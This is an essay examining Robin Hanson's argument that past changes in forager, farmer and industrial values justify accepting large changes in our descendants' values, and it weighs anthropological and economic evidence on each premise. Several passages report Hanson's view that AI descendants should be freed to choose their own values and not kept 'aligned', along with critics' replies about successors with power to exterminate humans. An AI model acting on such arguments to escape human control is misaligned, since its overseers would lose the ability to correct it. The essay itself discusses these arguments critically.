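# Forager, farmer and industrial values as a precedent for accepting our descendants' values

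## What is the argument from past changes in values?

The argument from past changes in values, or the precedent argument for short, is that people should be ready to accept changes in their descendants' values as large as those in the past, including changes they would now find repellent. People lived first by hunting and gathering, then by farming, then by industry, and with each shift their attitudes to hierarchy, work, sex and religion changed a great deal. Most people alive today are content with where those changes led, and this is the argument's reason for accepting future ones.

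Much of the argument comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Early in *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of a society of uploaded minds, he writes that our descendants' habits and attitudes will probably differ from ours by as much as ours differ from our ancestors'. He also argues that new attitudes come less from moral progress than most people suppose, and more from people adapting to new situations. Someone who credits the end of slavery to moral learning can hope for more such learning, but adaptation to new circumstances does not guarantee that later people will be better by our standards.

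Hanson sometimes compares people's lives rather than their values. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson says that lives in the next era may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' from foragers'. But people who want much the same things can lead very different lives, so a large change in how people live is not enough to establish how much their values have changed.

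### Three eras, and a possible fourth

Hanson divides the human past by how people made their living. Forager values are the attitudes typical of societies that live by hunting and gathering. Farmer values are those typical of societies that live by agriculture and herding, and industrial values are those typical of industrial societies. His dates and rates are approximate.

| Era | Dates | Time for the economy to double | Typical community |
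|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million to 10,000 years ago | about 250,000 years | a band of 20 to 50 |
| Farming | about 10,000 to a few hundred years ago | about 1,000 years | a village of 500 to 2,000 |
| Industry | the last few hundred years | about 15 years | a metropolitan region of 100,000 to 10 million |

The doubling times for foragers and farmers are those of population, because most people lived near subsistence and output grew only as population did. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 when farming arrived and by nearly 70 when industry did. Hanson projects that if this pattern held once more, a new era would begin within about a century, and the economy would come to double every few weeks or months. He himself calls such predictions fantastic and admits that they rest on very few data points.

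Hanson guesses that the new era would start with ems, or brain emulations. An em is an uploaded mind, a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then build a model that processes signals in the same way. If the model were good enough, it would respond to what it saw and heard much as the original person would, and one could talk with it or persuade it to take a job. Its owner could also copy it like any other file, so Hanson expects a vast population of ems working hard for wages that barely cover the cost of running them. Many of his readers recoil from that prospect, and the precedent argument has to overcome that reaction.

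The closest parallel to Hanson's thesis is in historian Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). Morris uses the same three eras and argues that each source of energy limits which societies can succeed, and so which values are useful. Hanson reviewed the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, and was delighted to find so much agreement. Morris, too, suggests that a new era may begin by 2082, perhaps with brain emulations. He declines to call one era's values correct and another's mistaken, and holds that each set suited the conditions of its time.

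### The premises

Laid out in full, the precedent argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Values changed greatly when foraging gave way to farming, and again when farming gave way to industry.
2. Economic competition drove those changes.
3. People accepted the changes.
4. We, looking back, judge the result acceptable.
5. The change now coming is of the same kind.
6. So we should accept the coming change as well.

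Morris's publisher gives a stark version of Premise 1 in a blurb that Hanson quotes. It says that most people now think democracy and gender equality are good and violence and wealth inequality are bad, while most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, is unconvinced and sees "a largely constant human nature". He finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those of modern fiction, and ancient Roman historians make more sense to him than modern historians do.

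In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz retells, from memory or notes, a conversation that includes a related objection. A speaker he calls Katja suggests that instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else, change a lot, while an underlying core, such as experiencing happiness, has changed little. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how plastic human beings are.

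Caplan's evidence doesn't seem to address the changes that the precedent rests on, which are changes in attitudes to matters like slavery, rank and sex. A Roman historian can make perfect sense to a modern reader and still take slavery for granted. The suggestion of a stable core is a more serious problem, but for premise 5 rather than premise 1. If people kept the same core wants through every era, then every change that we now welcome left that core in place, and there is no historical case of people losing it and being content with the loss.

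Premise 2 links the past to the future, because if competition turned foragers into farmers, it may turn our descendants into something else. Morris accepts the premise for all three eras. Hanson accepts it for foraging and farming, when groups were so poor that a small advantage could let one replace another. He doubts it for the industrial era, when he thinks growing wealth changed values more than competition did. If Hanson is right, the precedent is less uniform than the numbered list makes it look.

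The case for premise 5 is clearest in Hanson's short reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on the risks of artificial intelligence. A later forum post reprints it as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson took a passage in which they warned that machines might outstrip us in every useful skill and unintentionally destroy what we value, and replaced the words for machines with "descendants". The passage still reads naturally, and he concludes that the worry has little to do with AI. Later generations could have more power than we do and different values, and it makes little difference whether they are machines or biological. Faster change causes more of this conflict within a single lifetime, because old people now live alongside successors whose values differ more from their own.

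The person who reposted the comment was not persuaded, and replied that one can call a computer virus or the design of a nuclear weapon our "child" without anyone concluding that we should treat it as we treat our children. According to this reply, Hanson needs to argue that the new minds resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Another reply in the same discussion concedes that Hanson's critique has more force for ems. A designer of artificial intelligence has to get the intended values into the machine somehow, but an em starts out with the values of the person whose brain it copies. Substituting the words shows that two fears have the same form, but whether they are equally well founded depends on what the successors would be like.

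### What "accepted" can mean

Premises 3 and 4 are both about approval, and people can approve of a change in values in at least four ways.

- Prior consent is agreement by people who hold the old values, given before the change happens and in the knowledge of what it will be. A band of foragers hears a truthful account of village life, chiefs and long hours included, and votes to settle.
- Willing adoption is taking up new values or ways without force and with a tolerable alternative open. A family that could go on hunting in good country joins the village anyway.
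- Later approval is approval by people who already hold the new values. A citizen of a modern democracy is glad that her ancestors stopped revering kings.
- Reflective approval is the approval that holders of the old values would give if they were fully informed and reasoned well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supplies an example in an essay on Hanson: Aristotle sits down with us, hears why slavery is wrong, and comes to agree.

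Premise 4 is only that later people approve of the changes, and people can approve of bad changes too. Carlsmith imagines that we make a horrible mistake and create a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They too would be glad that nobody had steered history towards gentler successors. Hanson himself expects the people of the next era to think their ways superior to ours, as the people of each past era thought theirs superior to what came before. If every era does this, our own satisfaction is weak evidence that past changes were good.

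Premise 3 is vaguer, and Hanson abandons it if "accepted" means prior consent. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most of the changes we have seen if they had really understood what was coming. He gives the example of nuclear energy, where the public of fifty years ago thought it could see the future unusually vividly and, in effect, voted against it. He says people have responded to the genetic engineering of humans in much the same way more recently. If long-run change has been good on balance, he thinks that is partly because most people did not know what was coming.

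This concession is awkward for defenders of the precedent argument. To support premise 3, they must now either look for evidence that people willingly adopted the new values, given the choices they actually faced when they took up farming or factory work, or argue that our ancestors would have accepted those values on reflection. The second option fits poorly with Hanson's other views, since he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

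### Three conclusions that people run together

The numbered argument concludes that we ought not to resist large changes in values. The same history can also support a forecast that such changes will happen, or a charge that we are inconsistent if we fear them while welcoming the changes that produced us. Discussions of Hanson often fail to distinguish these three conclusions. Someone can consistently accept the forecast and reject the recommendation, just as people expect earthquakes and still try to limit the damage.

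Hanson states the forecast plainly in both *The Age of Em* and his blog posts, and it needs no premise about approval. In his Overcoming Bias post on fear of AI, he derives it from three assumptions: humans are culturally very plastic; over the last hundred thousand years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change; and those rates are likely to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. It follows that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, with or without AI. This conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, because without a great acceleration the same reasoning predicts only the slow drift that people already live with.

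Hanson's forecast for the direction of the change has two parts. In an early version, Overcoming Bias' *Forage vs Farm Future*, he expected that people who kept getting richer would keep moving towards forager attitudes for a while, with less war, less cruelty and more sexual freedom. But if life stays competitive in the long run, he thought farming was the more promising model, because farming societies had found ways to get people to do quite unnatural things. Poor, hard-pressed ems might do well with a farmer's stoicism and self-sacrifice, and religious ems might more readily accept deletion when a better version of themselves came along. Hanson therefore does not expect recent liberal trends to last.

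Hanson makes the charge of inconsistency mostly in his writing on AI. Researchers call an AI "aligned" when its goals match what its makers want. Hanson replies that the future was never going to be aligned in that sense, whoever lived in it. When he told his followers this, most of those who responded still feared unaligned machines far more than unaligned humans. They thought humans must share more of our values, though they "can't explain much about why". In Overcoming Bias' *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that this treats digital descendants unfairly. He points out that each generation of adults is free to change its culture, and eventually outweighs earlier generations, yet many people are horrified at the thought of giving digital descendants the same freedom.

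One answer is that human and artificial descendants differ in a relevant way. A commenter on the 2012 reply observed that people have often differed from their ancestors but have not typically had both the power and the will to exterminate them. Carlsmith resists Hanson's argument even on the supposition that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants made a world that was worthless by our standards, even after we had thought it over. He argues that this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to exert more control over human descendants too, rather than to relax about artificial ones. Hanson's charge of inconsistency, even where it is correct, is a reason to treat the two cases alike but doesn't settle how to treat them.

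*The Age of Em* is more reserved about recommending that we accept our descendants' values than its reputation suggests. Hanson says he is mainly trying to foresee what will be rather than what should be, though he hopes some insight into policy will follow. He allows that readers tempted to fight the em future may be correct that rejecting it keeps them true to their core values. He asks only that they first try hard to see the new era as its typical residents would, and listen to those residents' criticisms of ours. In the chapter *Choices*, he says that whether the em world would be good, and whether we should encourage it, depends on the criteria one uses. He reports a study in which people judged possible societies of 2050 mostly by how warm, honest and caring future people would be, and hardly at all by their wealth, pleasure or freedom. Hanson suspects that such judgments serve partly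 to show respect for present norms. If so, they are a poor guide to whether a distant society is worth having.

To get a straighter answer, Caplan asked Hanson in Econlib (2016) to rate three things from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: the Earth as it exists, the age of em as the book describes it, and the age of em if it ends in human extinction within a year. In his reply, which Caplan published the next day in Econlib (2016), Hanson first protested that he presents himself in the book as "an expert on facts, not on values", so his personal values should have no bearing on its quality. He then reinterpreted the first question as one about the whole future, and gave a 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 to the same future with biological humans extinct a year later.

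Caplan was appalled that Hanson took off only a tenth of a point for extinction. Hanson replied in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, which he believes it is. The scores show which future Hanson prefers, but he didn't use the precedent argument to reach them. He gave the em future a higher score because of its chance of lasting, and the contentment of past generations with their new values didn't affect the score.

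His other statements range from wariness to advocacy. In the 2012 reply he coined the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything that affects values. He doubted that this was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would take, but admitted that it belonged among the possible responses. He went further in a 2023 Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. Its subtitle says that we must free our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become", and in the text he calls it a huge evolutionary mistake to fight one's descendants for being strange. That is the recommendation, or very close to it, though he now argues from kinship and natural selection rather than from past changes that people came to accept.

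Many people hold a looser form of the recommendation than Hanson does, and Alexander sharply attacks this looser form in his review. These people reason that their ancestors would have hated racial equality, secularism and open sexuality, that they themselves are wiser than their ancestors were, and that they should therefore approve in advance of whatever values come next. Alexander says they are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story set in an otherwise ordinary future where rape was legal and opposing it counted as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. They had accepted all possible futures only until someone described one they found intolerable. Alexander gives Hanson credit for describing a future that does upset such people, but is unsure whether Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it himself.

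Hanson is not comfortable with every change in values, as his more recent posts show. In Overcoming Bias' *Staying Like Foragers* he still explains modern attitudes as largely a return to forager ones, and he says he has loved the intellectual world they created. But he now thinks youth movements have been changing core values with little regard for whether the new ones help a society survive. He expects our civilisation to fall and less forager-like ones to replace it, such as those that descendants of today's Amish and Haredim might build. He would like to save much of our civilisation before that happens.

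## How different were forager, farmer and industrial values?

Premise 1 of the precedent argument requires that values changed greatly twice, first with farming and then with industry. Morris compares the two changes, but in the opening chapter of his book he limits himself to ideas about equality and hierarchy (in politics, wealth and gender) and attitudes toward violence. He suspects that most other values would show a similar pattern, and he invites critics to prove him wrong by examining them. Values about work, sex and religion would be obvious ones to examine.

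The table below follows a summary of Morris's book that the philosopher John Danaher wrote for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Industrial societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Hostile: leaders are temporary, and the group mocks anyone who gives orders | Favourable: some people are born to rule and others to obey | Hostile, at least in theory: everyone is equal before the law |
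| Wealth inequality | Hostile: people expect one another to share | Favourable | Mixed: equal opportunity matters more than equal outcomes |
| Gender inequality | Mildly favourable: men usually lead, but sexual rules are relaxed | Strongly favourable, with close control of women's chastity | Hostile |
| Violence | Acceptable in some disputes | Wrong between neighbours, legitimate for rulers | Wrong in almost all cases |

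Farmers' values differ most from those of the other two groups. On political hierarchy, industrial people are much closer to foragers than either group is to farmers, and only attitudes to violence changed in the same direction both times. So even if the shifts to farming and then to industry each changed values a lot, the second partly reversed the first, and people today may be closer to foragers in their values than the size of those changes would suggest.

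Morris calls his three sets of values ideal types, meaning rough averages from which any real society will depart. Danaher adds a working definition, on which a group values a thing if its members tend to act in favour of it, punish people who deviate, and express approval of it. These signs can conflict. For example, a serf who bows to his lord every morning behaves as though he values rank, but he may hate his lord.

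### How foragers kept one another equal

The best-known account of forager equality is *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. He thinks foragers do have the urge to dominate. In most bands some man is stronger, more ambitious or a better hunter than the rest, and if he starts giving orders, the others combine against him. They may begin by criticising or ridiculing him. If he persists, they ignore him, move camp without him or drive him out, and in extreme cases they kill him. Hunting weapons help them, because a weak man with a poisoned arrow can kill a strong one. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many dominate anyone who tries to dominate them, and Morris calls the same groups "coalitions of losers".

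Richard Lee, an anthropologist who lived with the !Kung San of the Kalahari, describes a mild form of this in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969). He bought a very large ox for a feast, and for days his neighbours told him it was a miserable bag of bones. They did the same to any hunter who made a big kill. They explained that a young man who brings in a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, so they belittle the meat to humble him.

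This is better evidence of a value than equal possessions would be. People who carry everything they own from camp to camp have little chance to grow rich, whether or not they want to. But the !Kung had a rule, enforced it and could explain its purpose, so their case meets all three parts of Danaher's definition.

### How unequal were they?

Economists and archaeologists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Danaher reports Morris's averages as 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farmers. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009) found similar averages in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, which compared 21 populations. They counted three kinds of wealth: material goods such as land and livestock, bodily assets such as strength and hunting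 skill, and social ties. They also measured how closely children's wealth followed their parents'.

Their most useful result for testing Morris concerns horticulturalists, people who grow crops in small plots, usually with hand tools. They are farmers in that they live off domesticated plants, but their wealth was hardly more unequal than that of foragers, and parents passed on about as little of it. Inequality was much greater among herders and among farmers who owned scarce land. So planting crops doesn't seem to have been enough to make people unequal without property that a family could keep, defend and leave to its children.

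Archaeologists have since found something similar over a much longer period. In a group of studies published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, they used the sizes of about 50,000 houses, from more than 1,000 settlements around the world, as a rough guide to differences in wealth. Timothy Kohler and colleagues, in *Economic Inequality Is Fueled by Population Scale, Land-Limited Production, and Settlement Hierarchies across the Archaeological Record*, attribute the rise in inequality to the three causes in their title, all of which generally took hold long after people first planted crops. Gary Feinman and colleagues, in *Assessing Grand Narratives of Economic Inequality across Time*, stress how much the course of inequality varied. Some large farming societies stayed fairly equal for centuries, so neither farming nor size automatically led to steep inequality.

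House sizes don't show whether people approved of the differences. The Stone Centre's *The mismeasure of human history* makes this complaint about earlier research of the same kind. It grants that the papers are more cautious than the headlines about them, but objects that they treat wealth very abstractly, mostly leave aside how people turned goods into power over others, and don't address questions of value at all. A family with the biggest house in the village might have commanded everyone's obedience, or might just have had more children.

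Morris's comparison has another problem when it reaches the industrial era. According to Danaher, Morris thinks a Gini of between 0.25 and 0.35 is the most sustainable level for industrial societies, which would put them close to foragers. But *Each age gets the inequality it needs* (Morris 2016), a set of lecture slides, labels the chart as income inequality and gives separate figures for rich countries before and after tax. Borgerhoff Mulder and her colleagues measured wealth, which is much more unequal than income. In most rich countries today, the Gini for wealth is above 0.6, so industrial societies are more unequal in wealth than the farmers in that study. Modern people have returned to something like forager ideals in politics, but they accept differences in property that a forager band would have found outrageous.

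### Foragers with slaves and nobles

On the north-west coast of North America, foragers lived in permanent villages and ate stored salmon through the winter. Their nobles inherited titles, displayed their rank at great feasts, and owned slaves captured in raids on other groups. These societies make it hard to say that foraging leads people to value equality.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow emphasize this case in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They note that many foragers in neighbouring California lived without slavery, and argue that each people partly defined itself by refusing to live like the other. They also give examples of foragers who changed their politics with the seasons. On the Great Plains, some nations appointed a police force for the summer bison hunt, with the power to whip people who disobeyed, and disbanded it afterwards. Graeber and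 Wengrow conclude that foragers experimented with many political orders and had no single set of values.

Morris treats such groups as exceptions that appear where wild food is unusually plentiful, and his slides list the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia as "affluent foragers". Even there, he says, no group of foragers ever set itself up as a class living off its ownership of the means of production. This is a fair defence of an average, but it concedes a lot. If a rich salmon river can produce nobles and slaves without farming, and a garden plot can leave people about as equal as foragers, then what matters is whether food can be stored and defended, and farming was only the most common way to get such food.

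Morris's defence also assumes that affluent foragers were rare. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) doubt this in *Human Social Organization during the Late Pleistocene*. The foragers whom anthropologists have studied mostly lived on land that farmers didn't want. Before farming, foragers could also live along the richest rivers and coasts, many of which were later taken over by farmers or covered by the rising sea. Singh and Glowacki argue that ancient foragers were probably much more varied than the small, mobile, egalitarian bands described in textbooks, and that some lived in large, settled and unequal communities. At Sungir in Russia, more than 30,000 years ago, mourners buried two children with thousands of ivory beads. The beads must have taken an enormous amount of work to make, and the children can hardly have earned them themselves.

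Living foragers are also a doubtful sample because most have spent generations trading with farmers, working for them or running away from them. One of Morris's slides shows !Kung San as serfs, and much of the case for forager equality rests on the !Kung.

Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe (2007) partly answer the worry about poor land. In *How Marginal Are Forager Habitats?*, they compared how much plant matter grows where recent foragers and farmers lived, and found no great difference. But plant growth doesn't measure food sources such as salmon runs, so their result doesn't rule out a lost population of richer and less equal foragers.

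This weakens the precedent argument's claim that one great shift in values came with farming. The argument can also no longer rely on a neat sequence in which each new way of getting a living brings a new set of values. But two neighbouring peoples who lived off wild food and disagreed about slavery are good evidence for Hanson's broader point that humans are culturally very plastic.

### What did peasants think?

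Morris says that farmers came to believe in hierarchy rather than merely submitting to it. They accepted what he calls the Old Deal, a bargain in which some people have the duty to command and others to obey, and everyone prospers if all keep to their roles. Rebels usually accused a particular ruler of breaking the bargain and demanded a better ruler. Russian peasants had a saying that the tsar was good and the nobles were bad. Twentieth-century anthropologists regularly met villagers for whom knowing their place was part of being a good person.

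The evidence for most of the farming era is thin, however, because very few peasants could write. Even classical Athens, which was unusually literate, had a basic literacy rate of only about 10 per cent. The texts that praise hierarchy were mostly written by people of high rank. Morris says that most of what we know about peasants' experience comes from archaeology and twentieth-century fieldwork.

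The political scientist James C. Scott argues in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that we should expect peasants to look more deferential than they were. People who depend on a landlord flatter him to his face and ridicule him in private, and the archives preserve mostly the flattery. Scott reads Russian peasants' loyalty to the tsar the same way. A villager who had attacked a tax collector was more likely to avoid being hanged if he said he had done it in the tsar's name. Peasants' public statements are therefore weak evidence that they believed in rank, though this doesn't prove that they privately believed in equality.

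Brent Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, a review of Morris, adds that farming societies often had two layers with different values. In Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia, herding peoples with a warrior tradition at various times conquered and ruled the farmers. These herders prized toughness, loyalty and honour, and were much keener on hierarchy and fighting than the farmers were. Morris leaves herders out of his scheme and plays down the omission. Ranalli also denies that slavery was necessary to farming or universal among farmers, as Morris thinks it practically was. He mentions the Essenes, a Jewish sect of the Roman period, as a community of equals in a farming world.

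Some peasants also rejected the Old Deal altogether. In China in the 1640s, some called themselves Levelling Kings and demanded to know who had given their masters the right to call them serfs. Morris answers that such people appeared only when farming societies were close to the limits of what farming could support. He may be right about the timing, but any !Kung hunter would have understood the rebels' question, and it's at least possible that many earlier peasants had thought it and kept quiet.

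The evidence is better for the change from farming to industry. Within about two centuries, slavery went from lawful in much of the world to unlawful nearly everywhere. Most rulers now claim to govern on behalf of their people. Even modern dictators, unlike the pharaohs, feel the need to hold elections, though many of these are shams.

### Violence

Morris estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of people in an average forager society died by violence, compared with about 5 per cent in farming societies, between 1 and 2 per cent in the twentieth century (including its wars), and 0.7 per cent today. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, he puts the overall fall since the Stone Age at about 90 per cent and acknowledges that some researchers dispute it.

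The forager estimate is the least certain. An old skeleton with a broken skull may belong to a murder victim or to someone who fell, and estimates from living groups depend heavily on which groups are counted. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) reviewed records of 21 mobile forager societies and found 148 killings. More than half had a single killer. Most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes or accidents, and these foragers seldom made war, although they killed one another fairly often.

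A high rate of killing doesn't show that people approved of killing. Danaher says that Morris's foragers did not favour violence but thought it acceptable on some occasions. In the interview, Morris explains the long decline mainly by the growth of governments, which frightened their subjects into behaving. If so, a farmer may have wanted to attack his neighbour as much as a forager would have, but held back for fear of punishment. Attitudes have clearly softened since, and in polls that Morris cites, a majority of people describe themselves as complete pacifists in daily life. But the drop in killing from 10 per cent to less than 1 reflects changes in both values and policing, and nobody has separated their effects.

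### Work

Hanson thinks work became harder, duller and more specialised when people took up farming. The usual evidence starts with Lee, who recorded how the !Kung spent their time over four weeks in 1964. Adults spent between 12 and 19 hours a week getting food. In *Notes on the Original Affluent Society* (1968), the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins used this to argue that foragers were affluent, since people can be affluent by producing a lot or by wanting little, and foragers had chosen to want little.

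Critics soon pointed out that Lee's count covered only four weeks and included only the search for food. When Lee later added making tools, cooking and other chores, the total came to a little over 40 hours a week. That is roughly a modern working week, though modern workers do their chores on top of it. David Kaplan (2000) argued in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* that Sahlins had also passed over hunger and high infant mortality among the same people, and that they owned little because they couldn't get more.

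Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) made a better comparison in *Engagement in Agricultural Work Is Associated with Reduced Leisure Time among Agta Hunter-Gatherers*. The Agta live in the northern Philippines. Some camps still depend mainly on fishing, hunting and gathering, while others do a good deal of farm work, so the researchers could compare people who shared a language and a culture. Those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside the home, compared with about 20 for those who mainly foraged. Most of the difference came from women, who worked away from camp much more where people farmed more. The Agta are one people, and they farm in a modern economy, but the result supports the old view that people lost some leisure when they took up farming.

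It is harder to find out what people thought of work than how many hours they worked. When Lee asked a !Kung man why he didn't take up farming, the man asked why he should plant when there were so many mongongo nuts in the world. The Greek poet Hesiod, who farmed in the seventh century BC or a little earlier, told his brother that work was no disgrace and idleness was. But not everyone in the farming era shared Hesiod's view, and attitudes to work depended heavily on who was doing it. Greek aristocrats also lived off farming, and many of them thought manual labour degrading.

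Morris suspected that other values would follow the pattern he found for hierarchy, but industrial people's attitudes to work don't. On his account, their politics have moved back towards those of foragers, while Hanson says that at work they are more like hyper-farmers. They take detailed orders from a boss and accept frequent public ranking, and most citizens who would never bow to a king see no contradiction in obeying a manager. A !Kung hunter would have refused most modern jobs, and employers had to train the first factory workers to live by the clock.

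### Sex, marriage and gender

Morris began thinking about how values differ between societies after an encounter in 1982, when he was a student on an excavation at Assiros, a farming village in northern Greece. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. One of the students asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris admits that the man may have been teasing a group of condescending foreigners, but the couple really were travelling that way.

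According to Morris, foragers usually took it for granted that men should lead, but they were fairly relaxed about sex. Wives whose husbands abused them often just left, and few people worried much about virginity before marriage or fidelity within it. Farming societies cared a great deal about both, because a man with land wanted to be sure that his heirs were his own. But the contrast can be overdrawn. *Evolutionary History of Hunter-Gatherer Marriage Practices* (Walker et al., 2011) found that in most recent forager societies parents or other close kin arranged at least the first marriages, so a young woman who might later leave her husband quite easily had often not chosen him.

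Farmers also differed among themselves. The economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough gave men an advantage over women, because ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with minding children. Where people farmed with hoes, women did much of the field work. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested her idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, using ethnographic records to identify which present-day populations descend from plough farmers. In those populations, fewer women have paid jobs, own firms or sit in parliament, and more people agree that men should have first claim on a job when jobs are scarce.

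Societies that already kept women at home may simply have been quicker to adopt the plough. The three economists addressed this possibility in part by using soil and climate, which affect whether a place can grow crops that reward ploughing, such as wheat and barley, or crops that benefit much less from it, such as millet and sorghum. The association held in this test. It also held among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who share laws and labour markets with their neighbours but had parents from different farming traditions.

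This study both supports and weakens premise 1. It is some of the best evidence that the way people make a living can shape their moral attitudes. But it also shows that farmers never shared a single view of women, and that the plough farmers' view has lasted for generations after the plough fell out of use, so that people who work in offices still partly hold it.

Industrial attitudes to sex have changed faster than anything else in this section. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner report in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014) that about 6 per cent of American women in 1900 had had sex before marriage by the age of nineteen, compared with about 75 per cent a century later. Approval came after the behaviour. In 1968 only about 15 per cent of women took a permissive view of premarital sex, although some 40 per cent of nineteen-year-olds had already had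 it. By 1983 the share with a permissive view had tripled.

Views on equality between the sexes have shifted almost as far. In a survey that Morris cites, 81 per cent of people worldwide said that gender equality is important, with 98 per cent saying so in Britain and 78 per cent in Iran. Poll answers like the Iranian one can be hard to interpret. Iranian law gives women fewer rights than men in marriage, divorce and inheritance, so either most Iranians disagree with their laws or they mean something different by equality than the British do.

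### Religion

Gods who cared about how people treated one another seem to have been less common among foragers. In *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion*, Hervey Peoples, Pavel Duda and Frank Marlowe (2016) compared 33 forager societies and found that all believed in spirits in animals, plants or places, but only a minority had a high god who took an active interest in human affairs. Hanson includes stronger religions with moralising gods among the things that pushed people to behave like farmers.

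A large attempt to date the appearance of moralising gods was seriously flawed. In *Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods throughout World History*, published in *Nature* in 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat, a database of historical societies, to code 414 societies from 30 regions for size, complexity and belief in supernatural punishment for wrongdoing. They found that moralising gods appeared after societies had become large, typically once they had about a million people. This finding counted against the theory, which the psychologist Ara Norenzayan defends in *Big Gods* (2013), that fear of watchful gods helped strangers to cooperate and so allowed large societies to form.

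For most of the times and places in the data, nobody knows whether people had moralising gods, usually because they left no writing. Whitehouse and his colleagues recorded these unknown cases as having no such gods. Since writing tends to arrive when a society is already large, this made moralising gods almost certain to appear late in the data. Bret Beheim and colleagues identified the problem in *Treatment of Missing Data Determined Conclusions Regarding Moralizing Gods* (2021) and showed that the result did not hold without that assumption. Whitehouse's team retracted its paper the same year.

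Members of the team then revised their data and tried again in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin et al., 2023). They still found no sign that moralising religion had made societies grow, and instead linked its spread to warfare, productive farming and herding. Other researchers dispute the categories. In *The Moralization Bias of Gods' Minds* (2022), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked people in a range of small societies what their gods care about. People often thought that even local spirits, which scholars had usually classed as indifferent to morals, cared about things like theft and dishonesty. If Purzycki and colleagues are right, forager and farmer religions differ less than either side of the earlier dispute supposed.

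On any of these accounts, the great moralising religions spread thousands of years after people began to farm. The first farmers and medieval peasants may have had very different ideas about what a god wanted from them, so "farmer religion" is too broad to count as one set of values.

Religion declined unevenly in the industrial era, and many people kept it. Morris tested part of this shift with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family and authority and places each country on a scale from traditional to secular. He compared the scores with the share of each economy that lies outside farming. The relationship ran in the direction he expected, but the economist Alberto Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, found it weak. The share of the economy outside farming accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation between countries, and even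 that depended on a handful of poor farming countries with very traditional values. Among industrial countries, Bisin saw almost the whole range of values.

Bisin makes a more general complaint that applies to every row of Morris's table. He says Morris more or less infers a society's values from its institutions, so that a society with a king must value kingship and one with elections must value equality. This makes values and institutions seem to fit more closely than anyone has shown they do.

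### Did the deepest values change at all?

Hanson argues that wealth moves people from farmer values back to forager ones, which he describes as a shift from conservative to liberal attitudes. Caplan also objects to this idea, writing on Econlib that rich people and rich societies are more liberal about social matters but more conservative about economic ones. His objection fits the evidence on wealth and work fairly well. Modern people are closer to foragers in their attitudes to sex and kings, but they let one man keep a thousand times more than his neighbour, which would have shocked a forager.

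Katja Grace, the "Katja" in the conversation Lantz retells, objects that the changes were mostly in instrumental values, the things people value as means to other aims. Perhaps foragers hated chiefs, farmers revered them and modern people elect them because that was the best way each group had to live safely and happily, which all three wanted.

Ranalli proposes security and autonomy as values that last through every era. Foragers could often have a fair amount of both. Farmers gave up some autonomy for the security of a harvest and a lord's protection, while aristocrats took risks to keep their autonomy. Industrial states have allowed more and more people to have both. Ranalli accuses Morris of picking hierarchy and violence because the eras differ most on them. Morris says he chose them because they interested him and seemed important, but Ranalli's point about the effect of the choice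 is fair, since someone who studied only love of children or fear of death might find the eras almost identical.

Grace's distinction between instrumental and core values is hard to apply, because almost any change can be called instrumental if the core value is vague enough. A father who kills his daughter for losing her virginity and a father who pays for his daughter's contraception may both want their families to flourish, but that doesn't make their values the same. People also often hold on to values that began as means, even when doing so harms them. Someone who dies for the honour of a king, for example, values the king as more than a source of security.

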